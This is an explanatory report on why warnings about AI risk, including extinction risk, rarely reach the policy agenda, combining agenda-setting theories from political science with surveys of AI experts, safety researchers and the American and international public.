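# Public alarm about AI risk and why warnings often fail to reach the policy agenda

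## How a warning becomes a matter for government

Most warnings about artificial intelligence (AI) concern either present harms or existential risk. Present harms are those caused by AI already in use, including biased decisions, misinformation, lost jobs and harm to children. Existential risk is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Computer scientists, company heads, journalists, politicians and clergy have given such warnings, which have had a very large audience since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. That year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on such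 risks, published an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful systems, and the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

For years, polls found that large majorities worried about advanced AI, yet few voters ranked it among their main issues, and legislatures did little about its gravest risks. These facts are compatible, since people can worry about AI but vote on the price of groceries, and their legislature can still fail to bring a bill on the subject to the floor.

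Since the early 1970s, political scientists and communication researchers have studied how the public and officials come to treat some issues, and not others, as matters for debate or action. They call this process agenda-setting, and they have studied it in pollution, nuclear power, smoking and other fields. Most of their theories deal with problems that had already hurt people, so applying them to a harm that has not yet happened takes some care. The premise that warnings about AI fail to reach the policy agenda also needs care, because AI became an election issue in the United States in 2026.

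### Concern, salience and policy attention

Concern is how worried people say they are about AI when a pollster asks. Salience is how high people rank AI among the issues that compete for their attention or vote. Policy attention is the time officials spend on AI and the action they take on it, through speeches, hearings, bills, laws and enforcement.

Concern, salience and policy attention are easy to confuse because they often rise together. But a respondent can be very worried about ten issues at once, whereas salience is a ranking, so AI can move up only if another issue moves down. Policy attention is limited by the number of hours in a legislative session. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found a gap between concern and salience in its own polling. In various surveys, around 60% of people said they were concerned about losing control of AI, while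 respondents in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

For a long time, few American voters ranked the environment as their top issue either. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, 4% called it the most important issue for their vote in 1984, 10% in 1988 and 5% in 1992. Congress still passed a major revision of the Clean Air Act in 1990, which shows that low salience does not rule out a law, though it makes one less likely.

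Widespread public attention doesn't guarantee policy change either. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a chapter of an open textbook, gives the example of American immigration policy, which is widely debated, but in such partisan terms that reform proposals are unlikely to win support from both parties.

### From warning to law, and where it can stop

A warning that leads to a law usually goes through several steps. Someone gives the warning, news outlets cover it, readers become concerned, enough of them consider it a high priority, officials spend time on it, and a legislature or agency acts.

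A warning can fail at the first step toward government if editors don't see it as a story. A forecast gives reporters no victims to interview and no event to cover, and a second forecast that repeats the first is barely news.

Coverage may also fail to produce concern. People miss the story, disbelieve it, or push it out of mind, as they tend to do with reminders of death. Trippenbach and colleagues cite search data as evidence. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through the 2023 statement, the pause letter and the Bletchley summit, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until press reports of suicides involving chatbots in late August 2025. These data are suggestive, but searches measure curiosity, and a person who is already worried has no particular reason to search for the term.

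Between concern and salience the obstacle is competition. People who are sincerely worried about AI may be more worried about rent.

Officials may fail to notice what the public cares about, or respond to only part of it. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Public attention to AI in general predicted congressional attention, but public discussion of AI's ethical side did not. Tweets are a poor measure of how the electorate ranks problems, and Schiff warns against treating the result as strictly causal.

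Finally, official attention can fail to produce any change. A committee may hold a hearing but draft no bill, a bill may die, or an agency may not enforce a law that passes. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes agenda-setting, when many ideas compete, from adoption, when the government selects one of them and formally makes it policy.

The chain is a simplification. Some warnings skip the public altogether, as when a scientist persuades a minister in private.

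### Specialists, non-specialists and journalists

A specialist is someone who does research on AI or its risks. Specialists include machine-learning scientists and the philosophers, economists and lawyers who study what AI might do to a society. A non-specialist is someone who warns about AI without doing such research, such as a journalist, celebrity, politician or cleric. The division is based on what people work on, not on whether they are right. Some people are hard to classify, since the head of an AI company, for example, may have years of research experience or none.

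Journalists pass on other people's warnings and also write their own. Most of the public hears specialists' warnings only through them. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives two cases in which investigative reporters helped expose a harm. One is the child benefit scandal in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The other is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether a defendant would offend again. The paper argues that journalists, unlike a company's own researchers, are structurally independent and so can report effects that the company would rather not publicise.

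In both of those cases the harm had already happened, so reporters could request documents and visit families. A reporter writing about a future loss of human control has nothing comparable to investigate and has to rely on specialists' predictions. Journalists are therefore likely to originate warnings about present harms but mostly to pass on other people's warnings about existential risk. An exception is the behaviour of AI companies and their test results, which exist now and which a reporter can uncover.

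### News coverage and public priorities

The theory of agenda-setting by the press goes back to *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), a small study of the 1968 presidential campaign. McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet definitely decided how to vote. They asked the voters what they were most concerned about, regardless of what politicians were saying, and which two or three main things the government should concentrate on. The question uses the word "concerned" but measures salience, because respondents had to choose. Over the same weeks, they collected the newspapers, magazines and evening broadcasts that supplied nearly all of the town's political news. They sorted answers and stories into the same 15 categories and separated major stories from minor ones by length and position.

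What voters emphasised closely matched what the news emphasised, with a correlation of +.967 for major stories and +.979 for minor ones, where +1 is a perfect fit. McCombs and Shaw then checked whether people were simply following news about the candidate they leaned towards. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities fitted the news as a whole better than the news about their own side. They explained this with a remark by the political scientist Bernard Cohen, that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about".

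Those correlations are limited evidence that coverage changes people's priorities. They compare a group of voters with a group of outlets, so they do not show that any one person changed priorities after reading anything. They also rest on a handful of campaign issues, where a near-perfect fit is easier to get than it would be over fifty. The paper acknowledges that the figures do not prove an effect. It does argue against the possibility that editors were following readers, since five of the nine outlets were national and none of the others came from Chapel Hill. Later work covered longer periods. Over the 1960s, news-magazine coverage and answers to Gallup's question about the country's most important problem had a correlation of +.78, which is lower but still substantial.

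Applied to AI, the theory concerns salience rather than belief. Many people already think AI is dangerous, so coverage would not need to convince them. It would need to be plentiful and prominent for long enough that people name AI when asked what the government should work on. A harm that has not happened is at a disadvantage because it produces few events to report, and a newspaper at the time of the 1968 study used only about 15% of the material available on a given day. A warning would do best when it could be tied to an event such as a lawsuit, a resignation or a new product. Heavy coverage of AI as a business story could also raise the salience of AI without raising the salience of its risks, an ambiguity that did not arise in the 1968 study.

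### The issue-attention cycle

In the same year Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, offered a reason why salience does not last. Anthony Downs was an American economist, and his example was the sudden popular interest in the environment. Public attitudes, he observed, had changed much faster than the environment itself. He thought that most domestic problems go through the same five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order:

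1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public is not. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they will be when the public takes an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after some dramatic series of events. With the alarm comes a euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem fairly soon.
3. People then realise what a solution would cost. Traffic and smog come from cars, and millions of people like having cars.
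4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, some feel threatened by the subject and suppress the thought, and some are bored. Another issue is usually entering its own stage of alarmed discovery by now.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. But the agencies and programmes that the government created during the excitement mostly survive, and the issue gets more attention on average than it did before anyone discovered it.

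Downs named three traits that make a problem likely to go through this cycle. First, most people do not suffer from the problem (he estimated that usually under 15% of the population do). Second, the arrangements that cause it bring real benefits to a majority or to a powerful minority. Third, it is not intrinsically exciting, or no longer is, as happened with urban riots once they were off television.

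Existential risk from AI has the first trait in an extreme form, since nobody has suffered from it yet. It also has the second, because AI is useful to many people and very profitable to some. Whether it has the third is debatable, because extinction is a dramatic idea but gives television nothing to show night after night. If Downs is right, there should be bursts of alarm after conspicuous events, then brief confidence that a summit or law will deal with the risk, then a loss of interest once people learn that safety might mean slower or more expensive AI.

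His first stage fits AI badly, however. With poverty or malnutrition, the worst was often over by the time the public noticed. With AI, the danger may be rising as the technology grows more capable, so a loss of public interest would be much more harmful.

The hopeful part of Downs's cycle is that institutions created during a period of alarm can outlast it. One example is the AI Safety Institute, which the United States set up in 2023 inside its standards agency, NIST, and has since renamed. Peters and Hogwood tested the cycle on American government organisations in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) and found that organisational activity peaks at the same time as public concern or immediately afterwards. A proposal for an agency or a law that is ready two years after the alarm has therefore probably missed the peak.

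### Streams and windows

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, built his theory around timing in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as a theory for ambiguous situations, in which there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. Kingdon separated three streams of activity. The problem stream contains the indicators and events that make a condition visible and suggest how large it is. The policy stream contains the proposals that experts, officials and interest groups have worked out, often long before anyone wants them. The politics stream contains elections, changes of government, campaigns and shifts in the national mood.

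Each stream develops largely independently of the others. Occasionally a policy window opens, a brief period when politicians are receptive and someone can join a problem to a proposal. If nobody does so in time, the opportunity is lost.

The theory gives famous warnings less credit than popular accounts do. *Pollution, Political Agendas, and Policy Windows* (1996) uses Kingdon's model to argue that air and water pollution had already grown from local matters into a significant national issue during the late 1950s. Many people date American environmental politics from *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, which came out in 1962. The book may still have mattered very much, even if pollution was already a national issue.

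A warning about a future harm is weakest in the problem stream, because there are no casualty figures, only proxies such as the results of tests on AI systems, and people can dispute what those mean. A forecast can still be enough. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases in spray cans would thin the ozone layer, and the United States banned most such uses in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. The ban was easier because manufacturers already had other propellants, so the policy stream contained a cheap solution. Where the solution is expensive or nobody has written one down, Kingdon's theory suggests that a warning will have to wait for something else to open a window, such as an election or a scandal over a different harm. The proposal that passes may then be one that fits the scandal rather than the original warning.

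### Long stability and sudden change

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, also American political scientists, studied how powerful industries lose, and they looked at much longer periods. *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), the proposal for their book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, traced eight issues through the twentieth century, including nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and car safety. For each issue, it examined news coverage, congressional activity, interest groups and regulation.

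The process usually begins with a wave of enthusiasm. In 1955 Americans expected nuclear power to be almost free. The industry and friendly officials built a small, closed circle of institutions, which political scientists call a subsystem, to run the field with little public attention. Such an arrangement can last for decades and then collapse quickly when people begin to see the subject differently and opponents find another committee, court or level of government that will listen. Two decades later, by one account, the public was just as firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous. Taken literally, that means about 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American nuclear power plant. The dates are loose, but if they are roughly right, the public can turn against a technology before its most famous disaster.

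Baumgartner and Jones's *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* later described the mechanism in terms of feedback. Under negative feedback, a system counteracts any disturbance, as a thermostat does. When one interest gains, its rivals mobilise, and policy stays where it was. Under positive feedback, each change makes the next more likely. In their example, a politician senses that voters care about the cost of prescription drugs. The more leaders talk about it, the more the public may worry, and the more reason leaders have to talk. Official attention can therefore produce public concern as well as respond to it.

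If policy changes this way, a warning about a future harm may seem to achieve nothing for years, and those years are weak evidence about what happens next. This weakens the claim that warnings about AI have failed. It is also a little too convenient for people who give such warnings, because the theory does not predict when change will come, and a failed warning looks the same as one that has not succeeded yet.

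Which warnings get through may also depend on whether the activity they concern has defenders. In their 1991 proposal, Baumgartner and Jones noted that drug abuse and child abuse have no politically legitimate defenders, and that opponents of a policy cannot offer a rival picture of the activity. Harm that chatbots do to children has almost no legitimate defenders either, but companies, investors and people who fear falling behind China can all offer respectable reasons against limiting the training of powerful AI systems.

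### Issues that insiders settle

In 1986, the political scientist William Gormley used the term "board room politics" to describe how complex issues are decided when they get little public attention. Citizens are absent from the discussion, officials and other elites decide, and the industry may capture its regulators. Schiff applies this idea to AI.

AI fitted that description for most of its history. Drawing on similar research, Trippenbach and colleagues expect American policy to favour fast development unless there is large-scale public pressure. They cite the lobbying power of technology companies and the views of the Trump administration. They advocate public mobilisation, so they have a reason to be pessimistic about policy made without it.

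A quiet issue is not necessarily bad for a warning. Insiders include scientists, and a few officials who take a remote danger seriously can act on it without first persuading voters. The outcome depends on which insiders are involved, and it is fragile because nobody outside will defend the policy if the next government drops it. In Gormley's account, a warning about a future harm can therefore succeed early and privately, but the advantage goes to whoever has the most staff and access, which in AI usually means the companies.

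Schiff cites Theodore Lowi, who argued in 1964 that people in a controversy can widen their support by redefining the issue as a question of who gains and who loses. A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. A frame about jobs presents AI risk as a question of who gains and who loses, unlike a frame about the technical control of AI systems.

### Two meanings of distraction

People who say something distracts from AI risk can mean either that other news crowds out AI or that one AI risk crowds out another. The arguments and evidence differ in the two cases.

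The "finite pool of worry" could apply to either. This is psychologists' hypothesis that people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one thing they worry less about others. Researchers have used it mostly to explain why interest in climate change falls in hard times. One possible example, reported by CBS News, is that the share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that the environment was a "top priority" fell from 56% in January 2008 to 41% in January 2009, a year that included the financial crisis. Pew has respondents rate each issue separately, so rating the economy higher didn't require them to rate the environment lower. But this is one drop in one year, and people may have judged that the economy needed the government's attention more urgently without being any less worried about pollution.

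The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that concern about one issue falls as concern about another rises. Evidence for it in the case of AI would have to show a fall in concern itself. A fall in AI's rank among issues is not enough, because AI can drop in rank when another issue rises, even if people are as worried about AI as before. If the hypothesis holds, a warning about a distant harm should be the first thing people stop worrying about when prices rise or a war starts. Otherwise, concern could stay high throughout a crisis and still have no effect on anyone's vote.

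The distraction thesis claims that, within AI, talk of existential risk takes attention away from present harms. A person can fear both biased software and extinction without fearing either one less, but a committee with time for only one hearing has to pick a topic, and so does an editor with one front page. Baumgartner and Jones found something similar in their coverage data, where every policy has competing images but public attention tends to settle on one at a time.

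Their finding is also a problem for people who hope that attention to one AI risk will bring attention to others. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children because they expect this to make AI as a whole salient, and the public then to demand measures against the larger dangers too. That may happen, but if attention settles on the image of a chatbot harming a teenager, legislators can respond with a law about chatbots and teenagers and leave the training of the most powerful systems unchanged.

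## What experts and the public say in surveys

Most Americans tell pollsters they are worried about AI, and AI experts as a group are more optimistic than the public. The most alarmed experts belong to smaller groups, mainly safety researchers and some staff and heads of AI companies. Surveys therefore don't support the common explanation that policy on AI risk is lacking because experts are worried and the public is not.

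### AI researchers

The most direct comparison comes from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the second half of 2024, Pew asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts many of the same questions. The adults belonged to a panel that Pew recruits by randomly sampling home addresses. Pew found the experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences and keeping those who lived in the United States. Pew could not weight the experts' answers because there are no reliable figures on the make-up of the whole profession, so those answers represent only the experts who replied.

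Far more of the experts than the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years (56% against 17%). Fewer of the experts were highly concerned about job losses (25% against 56%). But similar shares of the two groups were highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI (70% of experts and 66% of the public) and biased decisions (55% of each). Majorities of both groups worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

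These questions were about jobs, daily life and the country's prospects. An expert who expects AI to do more good than harm can still see a real chance of catastrophe. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports the results in Romanian. About 49% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. About 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI system would be a major risk to humanity within five years. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least a tenth of the researchers must have given both answers. The sample is small, but it is enough to show that some experts hold both views.

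AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016, asks them directly about extinction. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. About 10% replied, leaving 1,580 respondents after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

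AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

These figures cover both extinction and outcomes in which humans survive but lose power. The response rate was 10%, so the figures could be too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts also thinks that researchers at the leading companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the figures.

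Answers in the same survey depended heavily on wording. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which there was an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date was 2098, 56 years later. If researchers' answers about their own field vary this much with wording, the percentage they give for extinction is at best a rough sign of how seriously they take the risk.

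Some surveys appear to contradict AI Impacts. *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), on the website Intelligibberish, takes that figure from a report in *Nature* and contrasts it with the attention politicians give to existential risk. The figures conflict only if both surveys asked the same question, because a researcher who worries most about misinformation can still put the chance of extinction at 10%. Averages can also hide a division among experts. Severin Field surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found they fell into two clusters. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

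### Safety researchers and heads of laboratories

People who work on existential risk give higher estimates. In February 2026 the organisers of a small conference for leaders in that field asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to share them. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

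People who think the risk is small rarely make a career of it, so one would expect a high average from such a group. A commenter on the survey objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared an outlook, which the commenter guessed made up about 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers agreed that the event selected for concern about existential risk. The question also did not mention AI. One respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment.

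Heads of AI laboratories are too few to poll, so the evidence of their views is what they say in public. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, says that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development on 12 September 2026 and that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. They may be sincere, but both have products to sell and would benefit if competitors slowed down. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said the proposal did not go far enough, because the companies could stop on their own.

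Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed Irving and 11 other current and former laboratory employees on video. Irving put the chance of extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are overrepresented, so the interviews are not evidence of what most employees think. In Pew's survey, McClain and colleagues found that 39% of experts at private companies had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities.

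The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, ran a tournament that included both specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), the tournament's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI this century was near 3%. This may differ from AI Impacts' 10% partly because it covers only extinction. A commenter on the *Survey of AI safety leaders* calculated that the middle 90% of participants' estimates, leaving out seven people who answered zero, ran from less than one in a million to 37%.

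A wider definition has the opposite effect. IDM's article describes a study in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) consulted a panel of 272 experts from 37 countries over three rounds in late 2025. The panel judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, financial losses of $100 billion, or severe damage to democracy or privacy. A headline saying that experts fear a catastrophe could therefore refer to a cyberattack that caused losses of that size but killed no one.

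### How worried the public is

Public concern about AI is broad and, on some questions, steady. In early October 2026, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,506 American adults for Reuters, including 3,526 registered voters. Of the voters, 62% said that AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind, according to the Singaporean news outlet CNA. The share was about the same in August 2025. In May 2023, 61% of Americans told Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

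The wording in 2023 was a little different, so the three results are not exactly comparable. Even so, answers seem to have changed very little despite three years of new products, public warnings and reports of AI agents hacking into companies. One reason may be that respondents only have to accept that AI *could* get out of control, so someone who thinks the chance is 1% can agree as readily as someone who thinks it is 90%.

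Majorities also think AI is developing too quickly. In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% thought so, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* adds that about eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a nearly identical 63% for "too quickly" in February, but only 19% for "about right" and 2% for "too slow", with 16% not sure. The months between the polls may explain some of the difference, and people without an opinion may also tend to choose "about right" when "not sure" is not available.

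The gap between the parties varied between polls. Around the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans thought so. President Trump's opposition to slowing AI development may have influenced his supporters, though two polls by different companies are not enough to establish a trend.

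Concern has not risen steadily on every measure. Pew regularly asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). The share who were more concerned rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025. Bentley University and Gallup, however, found that the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a public turning against AI, which is true compared with 2025 but not with 2023. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, written by a pollster for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, reports that the share of people worried by AI has fallen over three years to around four in ten.

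People worry more about AI's threat to jobs across the country than in their own households. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. But in a June Ipsos poll, only about half feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The difference could matter for politics because voters may accept that a danger is real without thinking it will affect them.

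### How wording changes the answer

The share of Americans who expect AI to end humanity depends heavily on how the pollster asks. In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 adults for Yahoo News how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity, and 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely (SmarterArticles, *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction*, 2026). Eight months later, *The Argument*, an American magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters a similar question, and 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain, *NEW POLL*, 2026). Differences in the questions and samples explain this gap better than a halving of public fear in eight months, since the Reuters/Ipsos figure did not move in over a year.

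In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 Americans recruited online and adjusted their answers to match the population. Shortly before, YouGov had found that 44% of respondents thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would cause human extinction, but its question had no time limit. Rethink Priorities added time limits and estimated that 9% of adults thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years.

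The word "concerned" was also ambiguous. In the same YouGov poll, 46% were very or somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that respondents might have meant that this was likely, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it. When it asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects, 72% said little or not at all. That was in 2023, before most people had used AI much, and daily worry may be higher now.

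The way a survey describes AI also affects the answers. Monmouth University described it to respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% expected AI to do more good than harm, compared with 48% in Rethink Priorities' survey. Monmouth's wording probably made people imagine something more sinister than everyday software, although the gap may also reflect the finer range of answers Rethink Priorities offered.

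Support for regulation seems less sensitive to question wording. YouGov found 58% to 61% in favour of a pause on some AI research, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities briefly stated the case against a pause and still found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers had shown that advanced AI was safe. The institute campaigns for such measures, so its figure deserves more caution, but it is not far from the others. In a Fox News poll, 77% of voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation.

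People give different answers again when they use their own words. Pew asked people who were worried about AI to describe the main risk, and Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the answers in a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. The largest group, 27%, wrote about a loss of human abilities and relationships, such as children who never learn to solve problems for themselves. Fears about control came next, including the worry that society would be too slow to regulate. A notable share mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so some probably knew the idea of a dangerous computer long before they heard any expert's warning.

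### Where AI ranks among other issues

Respondents can agree that AI regulation is urgent without having to say which other issues should wait. Polls on priorities come closer to measuring salience.

In October 2023, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,203 adults to rate 15 priorities for Axios' *Poll* (2023). Regulating the use of AI came 11th, below health care, immigration and the war between Israel and Hamas, although 69% of adults said they were concerned about the development of AI. Only 27% called regulating AI a top priority, even though respondents could give that label to as many items as they liked. Another 33% called it important but a lower priority. However, the item was about regulation rather than risk, so people who fear AI but doubt that laws can control it might have rated it lower.

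*The Argument*'s poll in late May and early June 2026 asked voters to name only their top two issues, and 6% named AI. The magazine reported that 25% of voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not put it in their top two, and wrote in its headline that these people "don't care".

In this poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25% thought so but did not rank AI among their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought so and did rank it, which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, compared with 6% of all voters. Rounding makes the exact figure uncertain, but voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than voters overall to name it as a top issue. Persuading more people that extinction is likely might therefore do little to raise AI among their priorities.

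Blue Rose Research, the firm of the Democratic pollster David Shor, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but no other issue had risen as much in importance over the previous year. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* notes that AI ranked above guns, climate change and abortion, on which American politicians have campaigned for decades. AI competed mainly with economic issues, which dominated the public's list of national problems in *Americans See Health Care Costs, Inflation as Big Problems Facing the Nation* (Shepard, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,103 adults from April.

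The table sets out how far the result depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | What the pollster asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no time limit | Could AI get out of control and risk humanity's future? | 62% yes | Reuters/Ipsos, in CNA |
| Prompted, about action | How urgent is it for the government to address AI regulation? | 77% extremely or very urgent | Fox News |
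| Prompted, with a time limit | How likely is extinction from AI within 10 years? | 9% at least moderately likely | Rethink Priorities |
| Choice of one | Which of these is most likely to cause human extinction? | 4% chose AI, 42% nuclear war | Rethink Priorities |
| Rated beside other issues | How high a priority is regulating AI? | 27% top priority, 11th of 15 | Axios |
| Choice of two | What are your two top issues? | 6% named AI | Jain |
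| Open-ended, about risks | What is the main risk of AI? | 27% of worried people described a loss of abilities and relationships | Pew, in Wiblin |
| Open-ended, about worries | What worries you about AI? | Jobs, misinformation and privacy led | Axios |

### How one voter can count as both alarmed and indifferent

Suppose a nurse in Ohio thinks AI will probably end badly, perhaps in her grandchildren's lifetime. Her rent has gone up, and she is paying off a hospital bill.

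A voter might tell Ipsos that AI could get out of control, as 62% of respondents did. She might also tell the Associated Press that development is too fast, Fox News that regulation is very urgent, and *The Argument* that AI is likely to cause extinction. Judging by these answers, she is about as alarmed as a voter can be.

*The Argument* then asks for her two top issues. She names the cost of living and health care, which puts her among the 25% who supposedly don't care. If Rethink Priorities asks how much she worries about AI from day to day, she truthfully says "a little", because she mostly worries about the rent. She also thinks nuclear war is more likely than AI to wipe out humanity, so she is not among the 4% who choose AI as the most likely cause.

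Her views are consistent. She still thinks AI is dangerous, but she has more immediate problems that she thinks a politician could do something about.

Some people may also rank AI low because they feel helpless. In the Los Angeles Times article, Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, says his main concern about AI is losing jobs, including his own. He also mentions *The Terminator* and says, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". A ranked question doesn't show whether a voter who puts AI low feels powerless, thinks the danger is remote, or hasn't thought about it.

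### Intensity, action and cause

Pollsters have mostly measured what people believe about AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of about 1,800 survey questions in a database dealt with knowledge and judgements, and few with emotions or behaviour. Psychologists treat beliefs, emotions and behaviour as separate parts of an attitude. A person can judge that AI is dangerous without feeling afraid, or feel afraid without doing anything.

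It is hard to tell from these results how strongly people feel. "Very concerned" has no fixed meaning, and people who say it about AI might say it about most issues on a list. Rethink Priorities admitted that it had nothing to compare its finding on daily worry with, because it had not asked how much people worried about anything else.

Willingness to act is even harder to measure, since telling a pollster that one supports a pause requires no sacrifice. In the Yahoo News poll where 53% thought AI likely to destroy humanity, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. These users may still be sincerely afraid of AI, because one person's refusal to use a chatbot would make no difference to the risk. But the 53% figure alone is weak evidence of how many people would give up anything, including a vote for the party they usually support, to make AI safer.

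Polls are also a poor guide to why opinion changes. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at *The Argument*, thinks AI remains a theoretical danger to voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had overturned it. His poll gives this view slight support. Voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but supported one in software engineering and manufacturing, which he describes as the two most exposed to AI.

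In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that people who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry about it day to day. This link was stronger than the link between worry and a belief in extinction, perhaps because ordinary harms are easier to picture. But these are correlations from a single survey, and anxiety may lead people to expect more harm. To find out what causes concern or makes the issue salient, researchers would need to show different messages to randomly chosen groups, or follow the same people over several years. Dreksler and colleagues list the lack of high-quality tracking studies among the field's main weaknesses.

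### Outside the United States

Public First, a British research company, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers. That share is much higher than the 6% of American voters who named AI as a top-two issue, but "top concerns" is a looser category, and people may expect AI to matter more in five years than it does now.

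Public First's result also seems to conflict with polling that Trippenbach and colleagues reported in 2025. In that five-country polling by Seismic, a foundation that works on public awareness of AI risk, AI ranked low. But most of the issues that AI beat in Public First's poll were not the ones that ranked above it in Seismic's, so both results could be right. AI may also have risen in rank between the two polls.

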